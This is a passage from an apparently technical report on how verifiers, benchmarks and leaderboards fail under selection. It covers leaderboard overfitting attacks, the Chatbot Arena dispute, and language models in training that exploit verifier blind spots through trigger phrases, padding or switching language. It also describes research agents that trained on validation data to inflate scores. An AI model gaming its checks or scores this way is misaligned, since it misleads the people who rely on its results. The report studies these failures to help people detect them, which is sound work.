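|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 71.4% | 50% |

With $k$ submissions and $n$ scored labels, the false gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the gain, and quadrupling the number of scored labels halves it. The vote does much better than best-of-n sampling because every list kept adds a little information. The best single list out of 1,000 would score only about 52.6%.

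Reporting less exact scores does not help much. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but the attack still works with errors of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points in this example. Blum and Hardt present the method as a deliberate attack, but competitors routinely combine their best-scoring models by vote, and someone who did so in good faith would pick up some of the same bias.

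### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. An attacker whose lists score 49.7% and 50.3% then sees the same score for both and cannot tell which to keep.

One version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. For the random lists above, the margin would be about 1.1 points. About one random list in 13 would beat a starting score of 50% by that much. At most one in 430 would reach the next step up, and at most one in 90,000 the step after that. A thousand random submissions would therefore give the attacker only two or three different scores.

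The proof depends on counting. Scores run from 0 to 1 and each new one must improve by at least the margin, so the Ladder can only release a limited number of them. That limits how many different histories a competitor could see, and therefore how many different submissions could follow. A large enough test set will score all of those accurately. Blum and Hardt show that the error is at most on the order of

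$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this limit by about a quarter, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ grows 32-fold. The paper also proves that no method can reduce the error below the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$. The drawback of the margin is that competitors never learn about real improvements smaller than it.

### Testing many versions on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have no reason to submit random guesses, but they test several versions of a model and publish the best. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings.

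*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested unreleased versions under other names and did not have to publish the scores. In contests sampled from January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

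Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer would gain by publishing only the best of many versions. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They also show that a developer whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger rival that submitted only one version.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The simulated gain depends on how widely the versions' scores vary, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

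The two sides seem to measure different things. One version can outscore another because it is better or because it happened to get favourable votes. The simulation allowed for real differences between versions, while LMArena's estimate covers only score differences due to luck.

In a live experiment, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, and with margins of about 21 points, a difference of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who published only the higher score would have passed four competitors by chance. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's lower estimate presumably assumes less noise.

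The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. Chance alone is less likely to explain a difference that large, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

New votes can correct for luck. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Those votes come after the developer has chosen which version to release, so they work like Kaggle's final ranking.

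New votes cannot correct for a preference that most voters share. If voters reliably favour longer answers, the wordiest version will keep winning however many votes it gets. Whether that is an error depends on the goal. According to The Decoder, the operators said it was good if testing helped models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". But for someone who wants to know which model is most accurate, the preference for long answers is a source of error.

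Developers can also use the votes and prompts for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. That is a fair reason not to expect the same gain on the real leaderboard, but the experiment still suggests that a model can specialise in the kind of prompt that the leaderboard's users submit.

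Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and believe that only some developers knew about the option.

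A developer who deliberately picks the best of 27 versions can exploit the leaderboard's errors without intending to. The developer may believe that the highest-scoring version is the best one, and it often will be, without knowing how much of its lead came from luck or voters' tastes. This still counts as adversarial use in the sense defined earlier, because the votes decide which version the developer publishes. But the pressure from picking the best of 27 is weak, at about 3.4 bits of selection, although training on the votes would add more.

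### Old leaderboards and new test sets

The best evidence that reusing a test set often does little harm comes from image recognition. Researchers had compared models for years on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell for all kinds of models, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

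The drops were large, at 11% to 14%, but the researchers concluded that they came from slightly harder images in the new test set, not from overfitting. Overfitting should have exaggerated progress on the old test set, so a one-point gain there should have matched a smaller gain on the new one. The gain on the new test set was larger. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had already found the same pattern on a smaller collection of images, and suggested language modelling as one area for future tests.

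Kaggle's records allow a broader check, because each submission has both a public score and a private score on the part of the test set that Kaggle held back. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. The most popular of those scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and about 250,000 publicly scored examples. With yes-or-no labels, an attacker submitting that many random lists could have raised the public score about 8 percentage points above chance. In the competition itself, public and private scores were nearly the same.

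Among 34 competitions scored by accuracy, only one showed a substantial mismatch across all submissions, and its organisers had not split the test set at random. Two more showed a mismatch among the top tenth of submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had recordings from seven people. These exceptions fit the formula, since a smaller test set is easier to overfit.

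Roelofs and colleagues found faint signs of adaptive overfitting. In several competitions, public and private scores differed more often than chance would predict, most often among the top submissions and least often among each team's first submission. One would expect this pattern if reuse had an effect, though similar models can produce a similar one. The differences were usually below one percentage point.

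Kaggle competitors know that a separate test set will decide the winner, which gives them a reason not to tune their models too closely to the public score. Developers have less reason to avoid this on a leaderboard with no final ranking.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors may be following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. If they change their approach only when a submission clearly beats their previous best, they ignore the small fluctuations that the attack depends on. In one Kaggle competition with about 1,800 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own system.

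*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews further reasons that other researchers have proposed. Models for the same task tend to make the same predictions, so scoring a hundred of them reveals much less about the test set than scoring a hundred lists of random answers. When there are many possible answers, such as 1,000 categories, a random guess is rarely right, so a good score for random guesses reveals little about any one label. People may also respond to scores in limited ways, for instance by giving most weight to recent results.

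Bertran and colleagues favour another explanation, which is that a successful strategy usually takes very few words to describe. If the final model is one of $M$ possibilities that someone could have listed before seeing the test set, then with 95% confidence every one of those models has a measured accuracy within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40M)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. With 5,000 test examples, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for a single model and 4.2 points for a million. The random-guess attack escapes this limit because its final list depends on thousands of separate scores, so there are far too many possible lists.

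One test of this idea used research agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus. One agent developed models for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only their scores on a validation set. Another agent then summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent given only this summary and the training data matched the original score to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases.

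The agents did not noticeably overfit on any of the eight tasks, which included language modelling and training a reward model. They did equally well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best, which is similar to the feedback given under the Ladder.

### What changes with language models

Researchers often reuse test data with language models too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the example of RoBERTa, an early language model. RoBERTa's developers kept the version that scored best on the validation data of GLUE, a set of language tasks, and reported results on the same data. To measure the effect of this practice, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three GLUE tasks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns. They then compared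 choosing the best combination on the test set with choosing it on separate data.

Choosing settings on the test set inflated scores on every task, but usually by less than scores varied between runs. On the two image tasks, both methods picked the same model in over 40% of runs. On the GLUE paraphrase recognition task, they did so in only about 12%, and the inflation was slightly larger than the ordinary variation for half of the models. The models' ranking hardly changed when the researchers chose every model's settings on the test set, but a developer who did this while its rivals did not would gain an unfair advantage.

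These results are reassuring about moderate reuse with a single score. But the language models were small, with at most 142 million parameters, and choosing among 30 random combinations of settings exerts little selection pressure. Benchmarks for newer models also often report a separate score for each task.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show how an attacker can exploit this extra information. They adapted the random-guess attack to four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, which assigned each question at random to one of two existing models. Where only one model is right, choosing between them is like guessing a label of 0 or 1. The attacker kept the routers that did well and combined them by majority vote, as with the random lists.

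The leaderboard either published a router's overall score whenever the router set a new record, or published its scores on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. The researchers then counted how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | False winner, overall score only | False winner, score for each task |
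|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions in 250 trials. The task scores helped the attacker because a router could be the best on many different combinations of tasks, so one that was poor overall could still get its scores published. This weakens the claim that developers are safe if they respond only to clear records.

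Requiring a clear improvement, as the Ladder does, reduced false winners but did not eliminate them. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a percentage point lowered the rate of false winners to 8% for overall scores and to 67% for task scores.

Allouah and Duchi also prove that task scores can greatly increase the number of test questions needed in the worst case. With a fixed number of tasks, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the benchmark has enough tasks and users can weight them freely, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

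These results come from an attack designed to find the weakness. It used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than Meta's 27 versions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development exploits task scores this way. The attacks therefore do not show that current rankings are wrong, but the earlier evidence on images does not settle the question for language models either.

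### Leaked questions, faulty answers and missing tasks

If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, even its first submission may score too high. A hidden test set prevents this leak, but developers can still overfit to the set by using scores from repeated submissions to guide changes to their models.

Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data as well as the scores, and told them to maximise accuracy on it by any means. On several tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents often trained their models on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these false gains. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of access to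 the data. But the same kind of agent had not shown this problem after hundreds of rounds with scores alone.

Faulty test items can also inflate a score without any leak or reuse, as the two wrongly stated problems in PutnamBench did for DeepSeek. Selection can make such faults matter more, since a model that matches a wrong answer key scores higher than one that gives the right answer.

New questions of the same kind can reveal both leaks and adaptive overfitting. A leak can inflate even a first submission, while adaptive overfitting builds up over many submissions. New questions may not reveal a faulty item if whoever writes them repeats the original mistake, so someone has to compare the answer key with what the question was supposed to ask.

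New questions also cannot reveal that a benchmark omits important tasks. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer who gradually learns which tasks a benchmark covers and concentrates on those. The developer really does improve at these tasks, so its scores stay high on new questions, but it neglects everything else. In the model, choosing tasks at random encourages broader work at first, but the benefit fades as the developer sees more rounds. The evaluators then have to keep adding kinds of task that the benchmark had missed.

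## What the cases share and how to judge a verifier's use

A chlamydia test, a proof checker and a public leaderboard work in very different ways, but one short argument explains how each can go wrong. It has four premises:

1. The verifier has a blind spot, so it regularly accepts some kind of wrong output.
2. The process that supplies the outputs can produce that kind.
3. When the verifier accepts such an output, the process goes on to produce more like it, or people are more likely to use it.
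4. Passing that way is easier or more reliable than passing properly.

If all four premises hold for long enough, the rate of wrong acceptances will exceed the rate measured on the validation sample. The premises describe a verifier, a supply of outputs and a link between them. None requires any motive, so the argument applies equally to a bacterium and a software team.

"Rate" can mean the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, or the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The two usually rise together. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in its arithmetic experiments with trigger words, where models trained partly with a perfect verifier often learned to write the trigger and still get the sum right. The flawed verifier would have accepted almost any mistake these models made, but they made fewer. The argument here concerns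 the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, because that is what people who rely on the verifier encounter.

### Where a premise fails

The first premise fails when errors are random, because the wrong outputs that pass have nothing in common. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short programming tasks and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score under normal training, although given the margin of error, the loss could have been nearly three points.

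Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model was given a problem, and they note that this does not represent a lasting blind spot. An error that arises at random can still persist. A typo in an answer key is an accident, but it rewards the same wrong answer every time, so it is a blind spot for that question. Blum and Hardt used random guesses to climb a leaderboard by exploiting accidents of this kind in a fixed test set. An error's origin therefore matters less than whether the verifier would repeat it on a similar output.

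Even regular wrong rejections do not satisfy the first premise, because a model can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another filled its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums, although nobody had wanted them to answer in these ways.

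The second premise depends on the producer as well as the verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, with a verifier that ignored padding in explanations. Starting from a true score of 0.672, the model lost 0.017 compared with exact training, which could be chance. After more preliminary training had raised its starting score to 0.764, it lost 0.087. The same verifier may therefore be safe with last year's model but fail with a more capable one.

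The third premise fails when nobody acts on the verdicts, as in a survey that counts infections but treats no one. It can also fail during training, because rewarding an answer on one problem does not always make it more common overall. Li and colleagues derive a rough rule for a wrong answer that a model might give to many problems. Training tends to favour the answer if the verifier would accept it in a larger fraction of the cases where the model gives it than the model's overall pass rate.

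Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "01" on each of 64 problems, and the verifier wrongly accepts it on 32 of them. Because the verifier accepts "01" 50% of the time, the answer tends to become more common when the model's overall pass rate is 40% and less common when it is 60%. Li and colleagues warn that other influences in training are about as large, so the rule suggests which way the frequency will move but not how far. Still, when they distributed a wrong answer evenly across problems, it ended up less common unless the verifier accepted it on every problem. An error is most dangerous when the model and the verifier are wrong in the same way on the same problems.

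Training can still make a model worse when the verifier gives it little feedback. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment, one run used the verifier that checked only the decision, which taught the model very little. The model's true score still fell by 0.094, as much as in a run where the model had learned to pad. With so little guidance, the model's explanations could get worse without affecting its reward.

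The fourth premise fails most clearly in image recognition and Kaggle. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, each percentage point models gained on the old test images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on new ones. For CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, the gain was 1.7 points. Roelofs and colleagues conclude from the Kaggle records that competitors found it easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites the same result for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had reused for even longer. The test sets had exploitable quirks, and competitors did keep whatever scored well, but honest improvements raised scores more easily.

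The advantage in the fourth premise can also change over time. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-word phrases as triggers that made the verifier accept wrong answers. Phrases that were rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers usually became rarer, presumably because the model learned to do the sums before it learned to use the phrase. An exploit may have to spread before honest work becomes good enough to compete with it.

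Under gradient training, a wrong answer can sometimes gain ground without any advantage in reliability. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to one problem with probability $\pi_1$ and the correct answer with probability $\pi_2$, and the verifier always accepts both. If the model has separate parameters for each of $N$ problems and passes this one with probability $V$, Li and colleagues show that

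$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

The more common answer grows more common relative to the other until the model passes every time. Under the simple selection formula, the ratio between two answers with equal pass rates would stay the same. The four premises are therefore enough to predict trouble, but training can also cause it when the fourth is false.

The argument gives no estimate of how large the increase will be, and the rate on the validation sample is a poor predictor of it. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model to err consistently in that direction. With both verifiers, the share of wrong answers accepted rose to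 nearly 100%.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Verifier | Source of variation | How verdicts feed back | Blind spot | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia in Sweden | Two companies' DNA tests | Mutation | Clinics treat people who test positive | A strain without the DNA that the tests look for | A test with a different target |
| GenProg | Test suites | Random edits | The search breeds from patches that pass more tests and stops when one passes them all | Patches that delete functions the tests do not cover | New tests and close inspection of the patches |
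| Best-of-n sampling | A reward model | Random sampling | The user keeps the highest-scoring answer | Answers unlike those the reward model learned from | A larger reward model, treated as the truth |
| CycleGAN | Checks of realism and recovery | Gradient steps | Each step adjusts the networks to improve their scores | Details hidden in faint patterns | Higher contrast and added noise |
| DeepSeek's prover | Lean, plus a rule that no complaint means success | Proofs sampled from the model | Training makes accepted proofs more likely | Two faults that hid each other's warnings | A reader of the paper |
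| Models trained on flawed verifiers | Rubrics, partial checks and other language models | Answers sampled from the model | Training makes accepted answers more likely | Trigger words, padding and shared wrong answers | An exact or stronger verifier kept out of training |
| Public leaderboards | Fixed test questions or visitors' votes | New versions from developers | Developers keep changes that raise the score | Quirks of the questions or the voters | New questions, which often revealed little overfitting |

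All the information in the last column came from outside the verifier. Halland comes closest to an exception, because the first warning was a fall in positive results from the tests that were failing. But the fall was suspicious only to people who knew how common chlamydia usually was. In most of the other cases, a blind spot made the verifier's results look better.

The evidence in the table varies in strength. The best-of-n experiments used a model's score in place of the true score, and outsiders had to infer what happened in DeepSeek's training. The experiments with flawed verifiers measured the true score more directly, but the researchers had often planted the exploit. Experiments with a planted exploit are better evidence of how an exploit spreads than of how often a model finds one by itself.

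### How the processes differ

Mutation, random editing and sampling have to find an exploit by chance, whereas CycleGAN's gradient steps could build one. Reinforcement learning combines the two. The model samples answers without knowing the verifier's verdict, but the update changes parameters that affect many other answers. A verifier that gives partial credit is easier to exploit by small steps, because even a slight move towards its blind spot earns some reward.

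Best-of-1,000 sampling can make an output at most 1,000 times as common, but repeated selection has no such limit. If a kind of output starts at one in a million and grows 10% relative to everything else each round, it makes up half of all outputs after 145 rounds. A person watching a single round probably wouldn't notice the change.

The number of rounds also affects how easy the damage is to undo. Someone who finds that the best of 1,000 answers is wrong can discard it, and the generator is unchanged. After training, the developers have to restore an earlier version of the model or train it again, and any data the faulty model wrote may already be in use elsewhere. Swedish laboratories could change their tests within months, but by then the variant was in every part of the country.

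When selection amplifies an existing exploit, a large enough sample of early outputs would contain it, as the Ethiopian malaria samples from 2009 did. But CycleGAN's networks learned their code during training, so no sample of their outputs before training could have contained it. Checking early outputs can therefore catch some exploits in advance, but catching others requires checking later outputs.

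### Questions for judging a use

These differences suggest five questions about any use of a verifier:

1. Do its verdicts affect what is produced next, or which output people use?
2. How many candidates or updates lie behind each input?
3. How long have people reused the same verifier, and how much did they learn from it each time?
4. Did an earlier stage select inputs with this verifier or a similar one?
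5. Has anyone measured its accuracy again on inputs that have been through selection?

Whoever produced the input has to answer the second question. A program that passed on the second attempt may be identical to one that passed on the two-thousandth, so the verifier's owner cannot tell from the program how many attempts were made. Developers who record failed attempts can report them with the result.

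Long reuse matters less when the test is large or reveals little, as in most of the Kaggle competitions. It also takes some care to establish that two results come from the same verifier. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that two configurations of one answer-checking library gave results 26 points apart and disagreed on 49.9% of individual cases. The accuracy of one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the other.

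The fourth question is the easiest to overlook, because the present use may seem harmless. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on explanations of real access policies not used in training. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, and its precision, the share of cited features that mattered, tied for the lowest. Yet it had the highest overall score, because the score also rewarded finding every relevant feature and padding lowered it only slightly on these policies. Nobody had trained the model against this score, but it penalized padding too lightly, much as the verifier used in training did.

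A worrying answer to one of the first four questions means that the old accuracy figure may no longer apply, not that the verifier has failed. Measuring the verifier's accuracy again can show whether the figure still holds. In the medical training described earlier, the stronger verifier remained much more reliable than the weaker one under the same number of updates, and only a comparison with outside judges could have shown this.

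### One verifier used three ways

Suppose a company has a language model that summarises safety reports and a verifier that scores each summary from 0 to 100. Ordinary summaries are accurate 80% of the time. The verifier scores accurate summaries between 60 and 90 and inaccurate ones below 50, and it accepts anything above 50. Its one flaw is that it gives 100 to any summary containing the sentence "Auditors confirmed these figures". One summary in 10,000 contains that sentence, and all of those summaries are inaccurate.

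| | Scoring a finished system once | Keeping the best of 1,000 | Training for 42 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the verdicts | None on the summaries | They decide which summary people read | They change what the model writes |
| Selection behind each summary | None | 1,000 candidates | 42 rounds |
| Summaries with the false sentence | 0.01% | 9.5% | 54% |
| Accurate summaries | 80% | 90.5% | 37% |
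| Where to measure accuracy again | An ordinary sample is enough | Among the winners | Among the latest accepted summaries |

In the first use, the blind spot changes the measured pass rate by about 0.01 percentage points. Someone could use the verifier this way for years without harm, as long as nobody revised the system in response to the results.

In the second, a batch of 1,000 contains the false sentence 9.5% of the time, and the summary with that sentence wins. The winner is still more likely to be accurate than a random summary. But the best of ten would have been accurate 99.9% of the time, because ten summaries almost always include an accurate one and hardly ever include the false sentence. The company uses 100 times as much computing power and gets a worse result. With 10,000 candidates, only 37% of winners would be accurate.

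The third column uses the selection formula from earlier, with each round of training based on the summaries that passed. Ordinary summaries pass 80% of the time and those with the false sentence always pass, so the ratio of summaries with the sentence to ordinary ones grows by 25% each round. The sentence appears in fewer than 1% of summaries after 20 rounds and in most of them after 42. Training by gradient steps would usually start more slowly, so the number of rounds is only illustrative.

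The same team might then use the verifier once more to score the finished model. The verifier would accept 91% of the summaries when only 37% are accurate, because the team had already used it to shape the model. The team could find this problem by asking the fourth question, even though the final scoring resembles the first use in that the team scores the model only once and changes nothing afterwards.

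### One malicious attempt and a million honest ones

Counting submissions can be misleading. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the company's verifier has only one attempt to get a false summary past it. The verifier's earlier verdicts did not influence the summary, so the use is cooperative by this report's definition, even though the person is attempting fraud. The verifier will probably reject the summary. Even so, the accuracy measured on the model's ordinary summaries may not apply, because a person who wants to deceive is more likely than the model to claim that auditors confirmed the figures.

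Now suppose the same person has a copy of the verifier and tries 50,000 drafts on it at home. If each draft has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the sentence, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will. The company still records a single attempt, but that attempt was selected from 50,000 candidates, so the use is plainly adversarial. To judge this, the company needs to know how many candidates anyone tested against the verifier or a copy.

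A low number of trials does not rule out a problem. The thief who changed the account number on his bank card did not need thousands of trials, because he understood what the machine did not check. Knowledge of a verifier can replace search, so it also helps to ask what the producer knew about it.

If a well-meaning team scores a million summaries only to estimate the pass rate, about 100 of them, still 0.01%, will contain the false sentence. But if it publishes the highest-scoring one, that summary will almost certainly contain the sentence. The team has done nothing dishonest and may never have noticed the blind spot, but its published summary is far more likely to be wrong than the outsider's single uninformed attempt is to be accepted.

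The result is harder to predict if the team instead makes a million revisions to a system and checks each one on a fixed test set. The Kaggle evidence suggests that tens of thousands of submissions can do little harm when the test is large and people make real improvements. A million revisions are a good reason to measure accuracy again, but they do not establish that the score is wrong.

### What further checks can establish

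A second verifier is most informative when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may miss the same thing, as the Abbott and Roche tests did.

Adding more verifiers helps only as far as their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 paper on panels of language models with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By a standard formula, the average of $n$ verifiers whose errors all have a correlation of $r$ with each other is worth

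$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Nine verifiers are worth only two if the correlation is 0.44. And if developers start to train or select against the whole panel, any blind spot that its members share becomes part of the target.

Researchers can also test a verifier before using it. Arunkumar and colleagues tested verifiers on explanations whose true quality they knew, including partial, padded and irrelevant ones. One verifier, a language model, gave the starting model's explanations a score of 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. The researchers informally expected training to exploit the inflated scores. But the verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time, and in a single training run, the model trained on it did as well as those trained on the exact verifier. Such tests can reveal only the flaws that someone thought to include, and the researchers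 needed an exact standard to know which explanation was worse.

Held-out checks use examples that played no part in selection. They can show whether an improvement carries over to new cases, but a score can drop for several reasons. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* separates overfitting to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounted for about one percentage point either way. Separating the other two causes required scores from many models. The researchers also found that they could almost recover the original scores by keeping only the easiest new images.

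A high held-out score does not rule out that a model is exploiting a blind spot in the verifier in a way that also works on new cases, as CycleGAN did with its hidden code. The held-out examples also lose their value once people use the results to choose what to build next.

An auditor can look for wrong acceptances directly by checking a random sample of accepted outputs against the real goal. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. This holds only for outputs from the same stage of selection as the sample, and only if the auditor can recognise an error.

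Selection makes such an audit easier because it makes the errors it favours more common. Before training, the company in the example would have had to read about 30,000 summaries for a 95% chance of seeing the false sentence. After 20 rounds, about 280 accepted summaries would be enough. After 42 rounds, the false sentence would almost certainly appear in a sample of ten. A small audit late in training can therefore reveal more than a very large one before training, although some of the harm may already be done.

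Training records cannot replace an audit. Moya and colleagues prove that even if developers know some accepted answers are wrong, they cannot use the records to identify which ones, or to make a correction that is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without reducing correct ones. Each audited answer rules out some possibilities, but unchecked answers may still contain a different kind of error.

An audit should report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all outputs as well as of accepted answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 90% while the wrong share of accepted answers falls from 20% to 10%. Accepted answers are now more often right, but wrongly accepted answers have risen from 8% to 9% of all outputs. Acting on an audit's results also takes care. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, simply training the model away from the wrong answers that auditors had found made correct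 answers less common too at first, because both depended on the same parameters.

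## Whether an adversary needs intent

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether to call pressure "adversarial" when nobody applies it on purpose. In one online discussion, a participant asked where such pressure could come from. The participant argued that a public chatbot has users who try to break it, but nobody is looking for flaws in a system that a developer trains in private, and if the system itself is looking for them, something must already have gone wrong.

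The usual answer, that the optimisation matters more than the adversary, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue on computer security for MIRI.

### Pressure without an opponent

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay that supports this answer, admits that many people are unmoved by talk of strange selection forces, because the phrase doesn't explain how anything goes wrong. The essay suggests that learning puts pressure on a developer's assumptions. Suppose developers reward a very capable AI programmer for good code and penalise it for every security hole they find. If it writes code with a hole they can't detect and they give it full marks, they have rewarded it for writing holes they can't see, although neither they nor the training program wanted any.

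A reader of the essay pointed out in reply that false assumptions can be dangerous without any learning, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. But the reactor's flaw stays the same until someone changes the design, whereas in the programming example, each undetected hole that earns a reward makes the next one more likely.

Scott Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* uses a number puzzle to open its case for thinking like a mathematician about alignment. The puzzle is to find the smallest number above 1 that can be written using only the digits 0 and 1 in every base from 2 up to some limit. The answer is 4 when the limit is base 4, and 82,000 when it is base 5. When the limit is base 6, nobody knows whether such a number exists.

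A scientist might say there clearly isn't one. If the digits in different bases behave like independent random digits, the chance of an answer with more than ten digits in base 6 is less than one in a million. A mathematician would still call the problem open, because nobody has proved that the digits behave that way.

The scientist's estimate is good enough for most purposes. A verifier's measured accuracy relies on a similar assumption, that whatever produces the outputs is unrelated to the verifier's errors, and training can make that assumption false.

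### Mistakes that an attacker looks for and mistakes that score well

In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) argues that people overstate the similarity between Goodhart's law and attacks on image classifiers. An attacker deliberately looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a system just chooses the option that seems to maximise its goal, and it may or may not have misjudged that option. He thinks the two have little in common beyond the fact that models make mistakes on some inputs.

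An attacker can exploit any mistake a classifier makes. Maxwell imagines a classifier that is right 99% of the time and an attacker with a separate one that is right 99.9% of the time. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, the attacker only has to find an image on which they disagree, and the attacker's classifier will be right about ten times out of eleven. A developer could stop this only by making the classifier almost perfect.

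Maxwell proposes a game for studying Goodhart's law directly. An AI system receives some examples of an unknown function and has to choose an input with a high value. Most inputs have negative values, and the system may decline to choose and score zero. An attack on a classifier is an unusual case of this game, in which the system has only two options and an enemy has picked one of them to deceive it. With more options, the system can often avoid risk by choosing an example it already knows is good. Maxwell adds that this may not work in practice, because the best action the system knows may suit different circumstances. He also accepts that attackers and optimisation may both push a model towards inputs that it handles badly.

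His distinction is useful for verifiers because an attacker may want the worst output that the verifier will accept, while selection favours the outputs with the highest scores, whatever their quality. Suppose the pass mark is 50, good reports score 90, and a dangerous kind of false report scores 60. An attacker can get the false report accepted, but someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 reports will almost never choose one of that kind, because a good report will score higher.

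Intent matters less when good work and exploitation compete for the same time or space. Suppose a team has ten hours to improve a program. An hour of real work adds two points to both the program's score and its quality, while an hour of exploiting the verifier's quirks adds three points to the score and nothing to the quality. A team that cares only about the score will spend all ten hours on the quirks, gaining 30 points and improving nothing. A saboteur who wanted a high score for a useless program would do the same. If an hour on the quirks added only one point, the team would switch to real work, while the saboteur would keep exploiting the quirks.

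### Where the taxonomy puts these cases

Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial" more narrowly, for Goodhart effects caused by an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. They call that person the regulator. The examples in the last column of this table come from the seven cases, not from their paper.

| Kind of effect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | Best-of-n sampling with random errors in the scores |
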